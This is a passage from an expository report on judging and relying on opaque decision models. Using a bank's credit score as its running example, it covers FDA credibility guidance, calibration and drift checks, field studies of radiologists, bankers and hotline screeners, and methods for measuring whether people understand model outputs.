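2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will have.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, with more demanding tests for higher risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

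Model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequences are both high, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks from images whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

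When a loan officer makes the decision, a bank can rate its credit model's influence as low only if she brings substantial evidence besides the model's score. If she has only the score, or almost never departs from it, the bank should rate the influence as high.

At step 4, the FDA recommends testing the model on data that developers did not use to build or tune it, for example from a different clinical trial or health system. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval, which indicates how far it could be off by chance. When a person takes part in the decision, the company should evaluate the person and the model together. For a bank, this would mean testing the model on applicants from a later year or another region, and measuring how well officers decide when they use the score as well as how accurate the score is.

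If the evidence is too weak, the company has options besides abandoning the model. It can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. It can also narrow the context of use. For instance, a bank could stop using the score for self-employed applicants until it has better data on them.

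The guidance recommends describing in detail how developers built the model, but it doesn't require explanations of individual outputs. For high-risk models, the FDA may request everything from the choice of inputs to the training settings. The guidance's main weakness is that it sets no numerical thresholds. The company and the FDA judge what counts as high risk and how accurate a model must be, so a bank that borrows the procedure should set its own passing scores before testing begins.

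The FDA took the concepts of question of interest, context of use and model risk from ASME V&V 40, an American engineering standard for judging the credibility of computer models of medical devices. The standard deals with models based on physics. Engineers who simulate the stress on an implant start from known equations, which give them some reason to expect the simulation to hold in conditions they haven't tested. A model trained on data about past borrowers isn't built on such equations, so its credibility depends more on how closely the test cases resemble the cases it will be used on.

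The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and even a final version would not be binding. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. A final version may have a different title, because the FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Drug companies already have a final international guideline, ICH M15, adopted in January 2026. It covers AI models and their verification and validation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026).

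### A calibration check

Suppose the bank lent to 200 applicants with scores near 30% before it set its threshold, and 60 of them defaulted within two years. That is 30%, so the score looks well calibrated. An analyst then separates the salaried applicants from the self-employed.

| Applicants scored near 30% | Number | Defaults | Default rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
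| Salaried | 140 | 28 | 20% | 14% to 27% |
| Self-employed | 60 | 32 | 53% | 41% to 65% |

The score is wrong for both groups, but the errors cancel out in the total. The contract suggested earlier, that default rates stay within three points of the score, therefore holds for the 200 applicants together but not for either group. A useful contract has to name the groups it should hold for.

Because of this error, the bank would now refuse all 200 applicants under its 25% threshold and lose the profit from the salaried ones. At the profit and loss per loan assumed earlier, salaried applicants would have earned it 300 euros each on average (0.80 × 1,500 − 0.20 × 4,500), or 42,000 euros in total. The self-employed would have cost it an average of 1,700 euros each.

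These figures are estimates. Chance is very unlikely to produce so large a gap between the groups, but the interval for salaried applicants extends past 25%, so lending to them at this score might not be profitable. The best estimate still supports lending, and each new loan would add to the evidence.

An analyst who examines enough groups will find one where the score looks wrong just by chance. If the score is sound in 20 separate groups, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will fall outside its 95% interval. The bank should choose the groups in advance, for reasons such as irregular income, and check any surprising result on new applicants.

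The loan officer needs to know that 30% is a poor estimate of default risk for both salaried and self-employed applicants. A note beside the score could read: "Of 140 salaried applicants with this score, 28 defaulted within two years. Of 60 self-employed applicants, 32 did." She also needs to know what the bank wants her to do in each case, and which applicants the figures don't cover, such as an employee with a business on the side. If the bank corrects the model to display 20% or 53%, it must tell her so, or she may make the same correction again.

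A score can be well calibrated in each group and still be unfair in some sense. With corrected scores, the bank would accept all 112 salaried applicants who went on to repay and refuse all 28 self-employed applicants who did. Each of those 28 could rightly object that her group's record wrongly predicted what she would do. Jacovi and Miller point out that no solution satisfies all of the several formal measures of fairness, so the bank has to decide which one to promise in its contract.

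A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If 30% of all applicants default, a model that assigns 30% to everyone is perfectly calibrated overall but useless for choosing between them, so the bank should also measure how well the model ranks applicants, for instance by its AUC.

### Drift and the date on the evidence

A model's performance can change after testing because the cases it receives no longer resemble those its developers used, a shift the FDA calls data drift. Drift can make a score poorly calibrated even when nobody's behaviour has changed. In the example, self-employed people make up 30% of the applicants with scores near 30%. If their share rises to half and each group keeps defaulting at its current rate, the default rate at that score rises to about 37%.

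The bank can detect this kind of drift within weeks by tracking who applies. It will take longer to notice that a recession is making salaried borrowers default more often, because the applications may look the same. The two-year default rate can only be calculated for loans that are at least two years old. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier but less certain warning.

The bank also stops getting evidence about applicants with scores above 25% once it starts refusing them all. It could keep lending to a small random sample of applicants with scores near 30%. At the rates in the example, each loan would lose 300 euros on average, so 100 of them would cost about 30,000 euros. Whether the evidence is worth that cost depends on how many applicants the bank refuses at that score and how fast its market is changing.

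For models that stay in use, the FDA recommends a plan that states what the company will measure, how often, and which results will trigger a retest. A bank might track salaried borrowers in groups of 100. If their true default rate is still 20%, a group would have more than 28 defaults only about 2% of the time, so a 29th default would be a reasonable trigger for a retest.

Standard documents exist for recording this evidence. Model cards report a model's performance, datasheets describe how a dataset was collected, and factsheets are declarations by the supplier. A buyer needs the record to identify the contract, the model version, the source and dates of the test cases, the results for each group with their uncertainty intervals, and who ran the tests. An accuracy figure without a date or a population can't support a decision to rely on the model, because nobody can tell whether the figure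 still applies.

The FDA sets no fixed expiry date for evidence and would make the frequency of checks depend on the risk. After a change that affects performance, the company may have to repeat parts of its plan, including retraining and retesting. A bank should likewise consider which parts to repeat after it adopts a new model version, introduces a new loan product or changes how it records income. New instructions to officers don't change the score's calibration, but they make any earlier evidence about how well officers decide with the score out of date.

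Evidence about language models may go out of date sooner. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can give different outputs for similar inputs, and that they can change when someone alters the underlying model or its instructions. Because testing every possible input is impractical, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how clinicians qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation under realistic conditions. One way to confirm performance is shadow deployment, in which the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its outputs.

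The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). This would let useful devices reach patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. A bank that rents a language model to read payslips can avoid some of this kind of risk at little cost. It can keep a few hundred payslips with verified figures, rerun the model on them on a schedule and after every change, and require the vendor by contract to announce changes in advance.

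## How decision-makers respond to outputs they cannot trace

A bank can collect good evidence about its credit model, and its officers may still ignore the score or follow it without reading the file. Researchers have studied how people working in a hospital, an investment bank and a child-welfare hotline use opaque outputs.

### Radiologists and three diagnostic tools

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours there, took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Each department had a neural-network tool that had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests but gave no reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own view of a case before looking at the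 tool's result, and the two differed in most cases.

| Department | What the tool returned | What the radiologist could examine | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | A circle around each suspected nodule, a small growth that may be cancer | A CT scan, which is a stack of cross-sections, and often earlier scans | Investigate the marked spot, and regularly change the diagnosis |
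| Breast (breast cancer) | Shapes around areas classed as malignant | Mammograms, earlier images and health records | Glance at the area and dismiss the mark |
| Pediatric (bone age) | An age in years and months, classed as normal or abnormal | One x-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | Look at the same images again and keep the original answer |

The chest radiologists could check the areas the AI tool circled, even though it did not explain why it had marked them. A white dot on a lung scan may be a nodule or a slice through a blood vessel. By scrolling through the neighbouring images, a radiologist could see whether the dot continued, as a vessel does, or stopped abruptly, as a nodule does. One radiologist found that the tool had circled three areas he had passed over. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such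 checks "AI interrogation practices", although they test for a nodule and reveal nothing about why the neural network marked the spot.

The breast radiologists also had several kinds of evidence, but they saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. They found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it, and their tool's outlines, which came without reasons, gave them little help with that decision. After years of seeing marks on harmless tissue, they regarded most marks as false alarms.

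In the pediatric department, the tool might report a bone age of 11 years and 8 months, though the standard images are a year apart. The radiologists wondered which bones it had weighted most, and one said they might disagree with its estimate if it relied on the wrist. The software could have produced maps of the areas that most influenced the estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature. The maps would have answered the radiologists' question, though nobody knows whether they would have changed the radiologists' reports.

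The study doesn't show that the chest radiologists made better diagnoses than they would have made without the tool, or that the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss its marks, since the researchers had no full record of patients' later outcomes. The departments also differed in workload, images and task. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore only suggest what might have mattered: whether the tool could reduce the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other evidence was.

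The published results did not persuade radiologists in any of the departments to accept marks they couldn't check, although a leader of AI research at the hospital thought that users needed no explanations as long as a tool performed well.

### Bankers and their software

How an organisation divides its work can make a tool opaque even to people who could learn how it works. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year study of four groups in an investment bank. All four groups checked their financial analyses before relying on them, but the checks did not always involve understanding the software's calculations.

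In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both took the algorithms for granted and did not understand them. In other groups, the juniors also interpreted results, and the seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. The bankers in these groups understood how the algorithms could affect an analysis.

Anthony (2018), in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, notes that such tools contain assumptions workers would once have made themselves. When juniors only run the software and seniors only interpret the results, the juniors have little occasion to notice that an assumption is odd, and the seniors may not know it exists. This division of work affected the groups' analyses and held back the juniors' expertise, with consequences for their careers. A lender could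 create the same problem by having loan officers enter data and pass the scores to a credit committee.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and drew on hundreds of items of administrative data, such as a family's past contact with child welfare and the criminal courts. One of its two models predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home. If that model's score reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

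The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores, though most were close to the right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 calls on which workers had discretion.

The workers took notice of the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. The share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score called for the mandatory label. They still did not always follow the label, investigating 66% of all calls that carried it and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

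They coped better with scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

These figures don't prove that workers recognised bad scores. A worker who relied mostly on the call and the records would disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, without asking whether a score was sound. Consistent with this, workers investigated about the same share of the calls that should have carried the mandatory label, whatever score they saw. Designers would therefore be safer giving users the kind of evidence these workers had than relying on users to spot faulty scores.

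De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest four likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the administrative records, which still held the correct values when the model was receiving zeros. They also had time to look, and they had learned to read the records before the tool existed. A study of past decisions cannot separate the effects of these four factors. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Anthony's findings on junior bankers give reason for doubt, because people may not develop the skill if software does that part of the job from their first day.

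The tool displayed neither an explanation nor its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs could have helped, because workers might have noticed the fault, but could also have done harm if workers had trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. Similarly, a screen showing "late payments: 0" would help a loan officer who compares it with the file but mislead one who reads it instead of the file.

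### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

The Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says of radiology, "We're stuck between distrust and dependence" (Radiological Society of North America press release, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, 2025). Such dependence is called automation bias. It can lead to errors of omission, as when an officer misses a risky applicant because the risk score is low, and errors of commission, as when she refuses a sound applicant because the score is high. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people turn away from a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than the alternative.

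Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, reviews experiments on both responses. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians to choose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Some saw a model's recommendation with a brief justification, and others saw no recommendation. The two groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the model alone. But when the model's recommendation differed from the choice of an expert panel, the clinicians who saw it did worse than those who didn't. Correct advice must therefore have helped roughly as much as wrong advice hurt, so a hospital that compared only the averages would conclude that the tool had no effect.

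Advice may influence people about as much whether they think it came from a machine or a person. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors diagnostic advice that people had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. The more expert doctors rated advice lower when it had the AI label. Yet good advice improved their diagnoses and bad advice worsened them, regardless of the label. The doctors' ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them.

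In a study of algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), participants who had seen an algorithm get some forecasts wrong tended to prefer a human's forecasts, even though the human made up to twice as many errors. Barot suggests that people may distrust algorithms from the start, and that seeing mistakes reinforces the distrust.

Another possible reason is that a model's mistakes are easier to count. Suppose a model makes the right lending decision for 80 applicants in 100, and an officer working alone would do so for 70. After 100 decisions, she remembers the model's 20 mistakes but not the 30 she would have made without it, because she never made those decisions. To compare herself fairly with the model, she would have to write down her own answer each time and check it later.

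People who lack such a record seem to judge accuracy badly. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants saw an algorithm's estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that a defendant would reoffend, and then made their own. American courts use COMPAS for the same task. The participants' estimates were less accurate than the algorithm's, and they could not assess either its performance or their own. A bank should therefore not rely on its officers' own assessments of how well they use the score.

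Participants in that experiment were also biased against certain defendants, which amplified the algorithm's bias. Results from actual decisions are mixed. In Kentucky bail decisions, judges departed from low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones (Albright 2019, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues). In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the tool.

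De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and fault detection, where someone could in principle find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. Yet banks almost always followed SCHUFA's poor credit scores, which are forecasts, so the type of task only roughly predicts whether people will defer to an output or distrust it.

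Rajpurkar warns in Radiology Today that the evidence on these biases comes from relatively narrow tools, and that models that detect many conditions at once could change how users behave. He co-founded a company that makes such a system, so his optimism needs independent testing, but he is right about the limits of the evidence.

### What shifts the balance

Experts tend to follow algorithms less than novices do, according to Barot. This protects them from some bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. In the psychiatric experiment, clinicians who were more familiar with such systems were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The chest radiologists and the hotline workers had more useful expertise, because they knew how to check a particular case against other evidence.

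Time pressure has had opposite effects in different settings. Barot cites Robinette and colleagues (2017) as finding that people with very little time to decide stay close to the algorithm's suggestion. The breast radiologists also had very little time, but they mostly ignored their tool. A likely explanation is that hurried people keep the first answer they have, and the radiologists had already formed their own.

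The order of advice and decision therefore matters, and both orders have drawbacks. People who see the advice first tend to anchor on it. People who decide first are freer to disagree, but changing their minds then feels harder, and they may look only for confirmation. Advice influences people most when they are in doubt, so deciding first should work best if they record a provisional answer before becoming firmly attached to it.

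Blame can lead people to follow a model or to check it. A loan officer who must answer for a bad loan only when she overruled the model is safer following it, but if she must answer for the loan either way, she has a reason to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. One chest radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that she couldn't trust a machine very far because she would still be responsible.

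Most professionals seem to hold the clinician responsible for malpractice involving AI. For *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 dentists, lawyers, forensic physicians and other healthcare stakeholders in Romania. When asked who should answer for such malpractice, with more than one choice allowed, 77.4% named the treating clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for these professions in general.

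People also respond to the direction of the advice. Hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. A breast radiologist said she could not cancel a biopsy of an area that worried her just because the tool had found nothing there. In both jobs, overlooking a serious case is the mistake people fear most. Judges in Maryland showed a different pattern when clerical errors altered the sentencing recommendations they received. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

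Bank officers who fear defaults may be good at noticing when a risk score is too low but let an unfairly high one pass. A bank should therefore measure separately how often its officers catch each kind of error.

### What clinicians say they want

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust electrical stimulation in response. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. Only three spontaneously asked for formal explanation methods, such as rankings of the most important inputs. Eleven cared most about the output, including whether it was safe and helped patients, and seven wanted clear limits on what the device could do. Some asked whether the training data included patients like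 theirs. Schopp and colleagues call what these clinicians wanted "practical intelligibility", meaning enough information to use the system safely.

One of the interviews also contains a good argument for explanations. A clinician had worked on a model in which a hormone level was a significant predictor. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised it as "complete nonsense", because the hormone level reflected a drug that only very sick patients received. He could object only because he knew which input the model used.

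Clinicians who try out a system with explanations tend to ask for more specific things. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports on psychologists at a Danish online clinic who used a model that suggests which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists found three features helpful: a plot of how uncertain each prediction was, lists of the answers that counted for and against it, and scores in a familiar questionnaire format. But they would rely on the model only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview, with safeguards such as an alert for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on how well the model performed, as well as explanations.

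Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*. Sixteen HIV-care staff in South Carolina tried a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure with a LIME explanation. The staff interpreted the risk through familiar measurements such as viral load, and they wanted explanations and advice they could act on. They also said that patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessments of risk, which puts them in a similar position to the loan officer who knows about an applicant's new job.

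The Danish psychologists worked with invented patient records, and the HIV prototype displayed illustrative risk levels that did not come from a running model, so neither study could show whether the features people liked would help them reject a wrong output. In the hospital, too, stated attitudes did not reliably match use. Radiologists in all three departments welcomed new technology, including AI, but only the chest radiologists regularly used the results.

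The clinicians interviewed by Schopp and colleagues said they were more likely to trust a system whose recommendations matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". This is a risky basis for trust, because advice improves a decision only when it differs from what the person would have done without it. If a result differed from their own view, the radiologists became curious and asked how the tool could know. Otherwise they moved on. Showing explanations mainly when the person and the model disagree would save time, but it wouldn't address mistakes that both make. One chest radiologist felt very comfortable reporting a clear lung whenever neither she nor the tool had found a nodule, so a nodule that both had missed would have gone unreported.

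Agreement was much wider in the Romanian survey, where between 84% and 91% of respondents supported each of several safeguards, including refusing to trust a system whose outputs nobody can verify. The chest radiologists showed that people can verify an output without tracing the model, but they need something to check it against. Three of the clinicians in Germany and Switzerland asked for access to the raw data behind the system's decisions, the request closest to what the hotline workers in Allegheny County had. Bank officers asked what they want on the screen may request this just as rarely, but a bank should still keep the applicant's original documents within easy reach of the score.

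## Measuring whether people understand

A loan officer may say she understands a score and be mistaken. A bank can test intelligibility by asking officers questions with right answers, both about what an output means and about how it would change if the input changed.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

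Application-grounded evaluation, the most rigorous kind, has the intended users do all or part of the real task. The bank's officers would assess real applications, and the bank would measure whether an explanation helped them find errors. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much human-written explanations help. This kind of evaluation is expensive because it takes experts' time.

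In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the task. For example, the bank could pay members of the public to predict scores from files containing only five facts. It could afford to test hundreds of people this way, but the results may not hold for officers who have full files and customers waiting.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a proxy, a property that supposedly makes a model understandable, such as a small number of inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. A vendor who calls a model interpretable because it is linear is using a proxy, and the buyer should ask who has tested that proxy on people.

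### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output, even if that output is wrong. With the toy credit formula, an officer would see a file listing the applicant's debts and two late payments, and the correct prediction would be 0.32. In counterfactual simulation, she sees the file and the score and predicts how a change to the file would affect the score. For instance, one more late payment would raise it to 0.39.

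Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking people what would have to change to produce a desired output. Later researchers have mostly specified the change and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do with many people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this version to language models, comparing the reasons a model gives for its answer with a written summary of which inputs mattered most.

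Counterfactual simulation is closer to what intelligibility means. Someone who can predict every output can also work out the effect of any change, but an officer may know that another late payment adds about seven percentage points at this level without being able to calculate a score from scratch. Knowing the effect is usually enough to correct a file or answer an applicant's question.

Neither test means much without a baseline. In a forward test for *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants saw 20 reviews with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for 10 new ones, first without explanations and then again with them. Their accuracy was already quite high the first time, which left little room for the explanations to improve it. Without that first round, a researcher might have credited the explanations for the participants' accuracy.

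Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests with four safeguards:

- people see explanations for one set of cases and take the test on others, so no explanation contains the answer;
- they take the test before they see any explanations, as well as afterwards;
- the test includes enough cases that the model got wrong to prevent people from succeeding by guessing the true answer;
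- people have to answer every question, so a method can't look good by explaining only a few cases very precisely.

Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted whether one model would class a film review as positive and whether another would put a person's income above $50,000. Without explanations, they were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points on incomes, with a margin of error of about 9, but by only one point on reviews. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10 points.

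The other effects of the five explanation methods were not statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% level, one on average would look significant by chance even if explanations never helped. The two positive results are therefore weak evidence that the methods work, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed moderate benefits.

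Practice may also explain part of a gain, since people in these tests go through the examples twice. A bank can check for this by having a second group of officers study the same files twice without explanations.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output are also better at using the model and noticing its mistakes. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

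Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and the screen either displayed its formula or hid it, which made four versions. All four groups saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest 100,000 dollars. Any difference in their behaviour therefore came from how the screen presented the model. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model.

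The formula with two inputs was:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had odd layouts. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

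People who saw the formula with two inputs guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw the one with eight inputs did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the second experiment produced the same result. A linear model with eight inputs would pass most proxies for interpretability, so buyers shouldn't rely on proxies alone.

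Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the predictions no more closely than people who could not see inside the eight-input model. People with a model did better on average than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

Seeing a formula made people's estimates worse for the apartment with three bathrooms, because they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw no formula. The numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the strange layout, or they may have anchored on the high price after working it out themselves. People without a formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they had guessed that it would predict a lower price.

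The later experiments help to separate these explanations. The second repeated the first with prices typical of the United States as a whole, with much the same results. In the third, people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and those who then saw its formula were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. The fourth didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction. Seeing the formula still made them worse at correcting mistakes, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation. But when a message in red warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, their estimates improved, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that people had overlooked the unusual combination.

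These were laypeople using one simple model, and experts may behave differently. Transparency can also still help people find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. The visible formula therefore helped people who had time to look for its weaknesses, but hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. In a bank, model auditors have that time, while loan officers mostly have to judge one application after another.

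A pilot for the third experiment revealed another possible drawback. People who had seen the short formula began to price new apartments more like the model did, even before they saw its predictions. An officer who has absorbed the bank's formula in this way may contribute less independent judgment.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Written explanations can make a simulation test too easy by revealing the model's decision, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose an officer has to predict whether the model refused an applicant, and the explanation beside the file reads, "Two late payments make this applicant too risky." She can answer correctly without learning how the model treats late payments.

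Testing people on different cases avoids the problem, but it can't show whether an explanation helps with the case it is about. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction for tests on the same case. An explanation leaks if a reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. The calculation has three steps:

1. Separate the items with leaking explanations from the rest.
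2. In each group, subtract readers' accuracy with the input alone from their accuracy with the input and the explanation.
3. Average the two gains, giving both groups equal weight whatever their size.

Suppose a test has 100 items, and 80 of the explanations leak.

| Items | Number | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
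| Not leaking | 20 | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| All, uncorrected | 100 | 60% | 83% | 23 points |
| Corrected | | | | 12.5 points |

The uncorrected gain of 23 points comes entirely from the leaking items. The corrected gain is (30 − 5) / 2, or 12.5 points, because the correction gives leaking and non-leaking items equal weight.

Even the corrected gain may be partly due to leakage, since people who read the leaking explanations could still have copied the answer. It is also sensitive to chance, because the smaller group's fall from 60% to 55% is a difference of one item, 11 correct answers instead of 12. With 13 correct answers, the corrected gain would have been 17.5 points. A buyer should therefore ask for each group's gain and number of items as well as the average.

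A good explanation can leak, because a good reason often points to its conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On the latter task, readers given one system's explanations predicted its output 94% of the time, but the corrected gain was −16 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead them.

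The readers in these tests were language models, which can process far more items than people can. Three of the researchers checked this substitution by doing 600 items themselves. Their results correlated with the language model's at 0.53 on which explanations leaked, but at only 0.29 on which ones helped. A vendor can use a simulated reader to discard poor explanations at low cost, but a bank still needs test results from people.

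### Questions about the scale and the threshold

An officer can do well on simulation tests and still misread the score. She may know that another late payment raises it from 0.32 to 0.39, but wrongly believe that 0.39 is the share of the loan the bank will lose. To find such mistakes, the bank has to ask officers what the score means.

Researchers often ask a few factual questions to confirm that participants have read the instructions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked how many of the eight facts the model used, and participants had to answer correctly to continue. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) gave people two short descriptions of decision processes and asked two questions about the details of each. Only about 69% of participants answered all four correctly. Officers are probably more careful than people doing paid tasks online, but a bank shouldn't assume that everyone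 has taken in a page of instructions about the score.

For an applicant with a score of 0.32, the bank could ask:

- Of 100 applicants with this score, about how many will default? (32)
- Within what period? (two years)
- Is an applicant with a score of 0.40 a better or a worse risk? (worse)
- What does the bank normally do at 0.24, and at 0.26? (lend, refuse)
- For which applicants do the bank's records show that the score is unreliable? (in the earlier calibration check, salaried and self-employed applicants near 0.30)

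Officers should write their answers instead of choosing from a list. If each of the five questions had two options, one in 32 officers who guessed would, on average, get them all right.

### What people say they understand

Rating scales are the easiest way to ask about understanding. Hoffman and colleagues, whose work Ashoori and Weisz drew on, asked users of an explainable system whether they were confident in it and whether it was predictable, reliable, efficient and believable. The answers measure satisfaction and perceived credibility. A bank has reason to care about both, since officers may avoid a screen they dislike, but the ratings are a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Sun likewise separates how understandable an explanation seems from how far it helps people achieve their goals.

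The simulation studies also collected ratings of the explanations. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students' ratings predicted which explanations helped them with counterfactual questions. Students gave some of the highest ratings to a display that combined four methods, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions. When Hase and colleagues had online workers rate written explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away. Asking officers which explanation they prefer may therefore lead a bank to choose the one that states its conclusion most plainly.

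Explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), participants played private lenders on an invented crowd-lending site. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and shading based on Shapley values showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

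Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and first demonstrated it with things like bicycles and tides, which people think they understand until they try to explain them. Chromik and colleagues suggest two reasons why Shapley values might encourage it. People may turn explanations of a few cases into a general rule that fails on other cases, and the values don't show how inputs affect one another, as in the earlier example of debt and missed payments.

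The statements in a scale may also fail to measure the same thing. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer related questions consistently and close to 0 when their answers are unconnected. Ashoori and Weisz measured understandability with two statements adapted from earlier work by Madsen and Gregor: "It is easy to understand what this decision-making process does" and "I understand how this decision-making process works". The scale's alpha was 0.11, below the 0.70 they required, so they left it out of their analysis.

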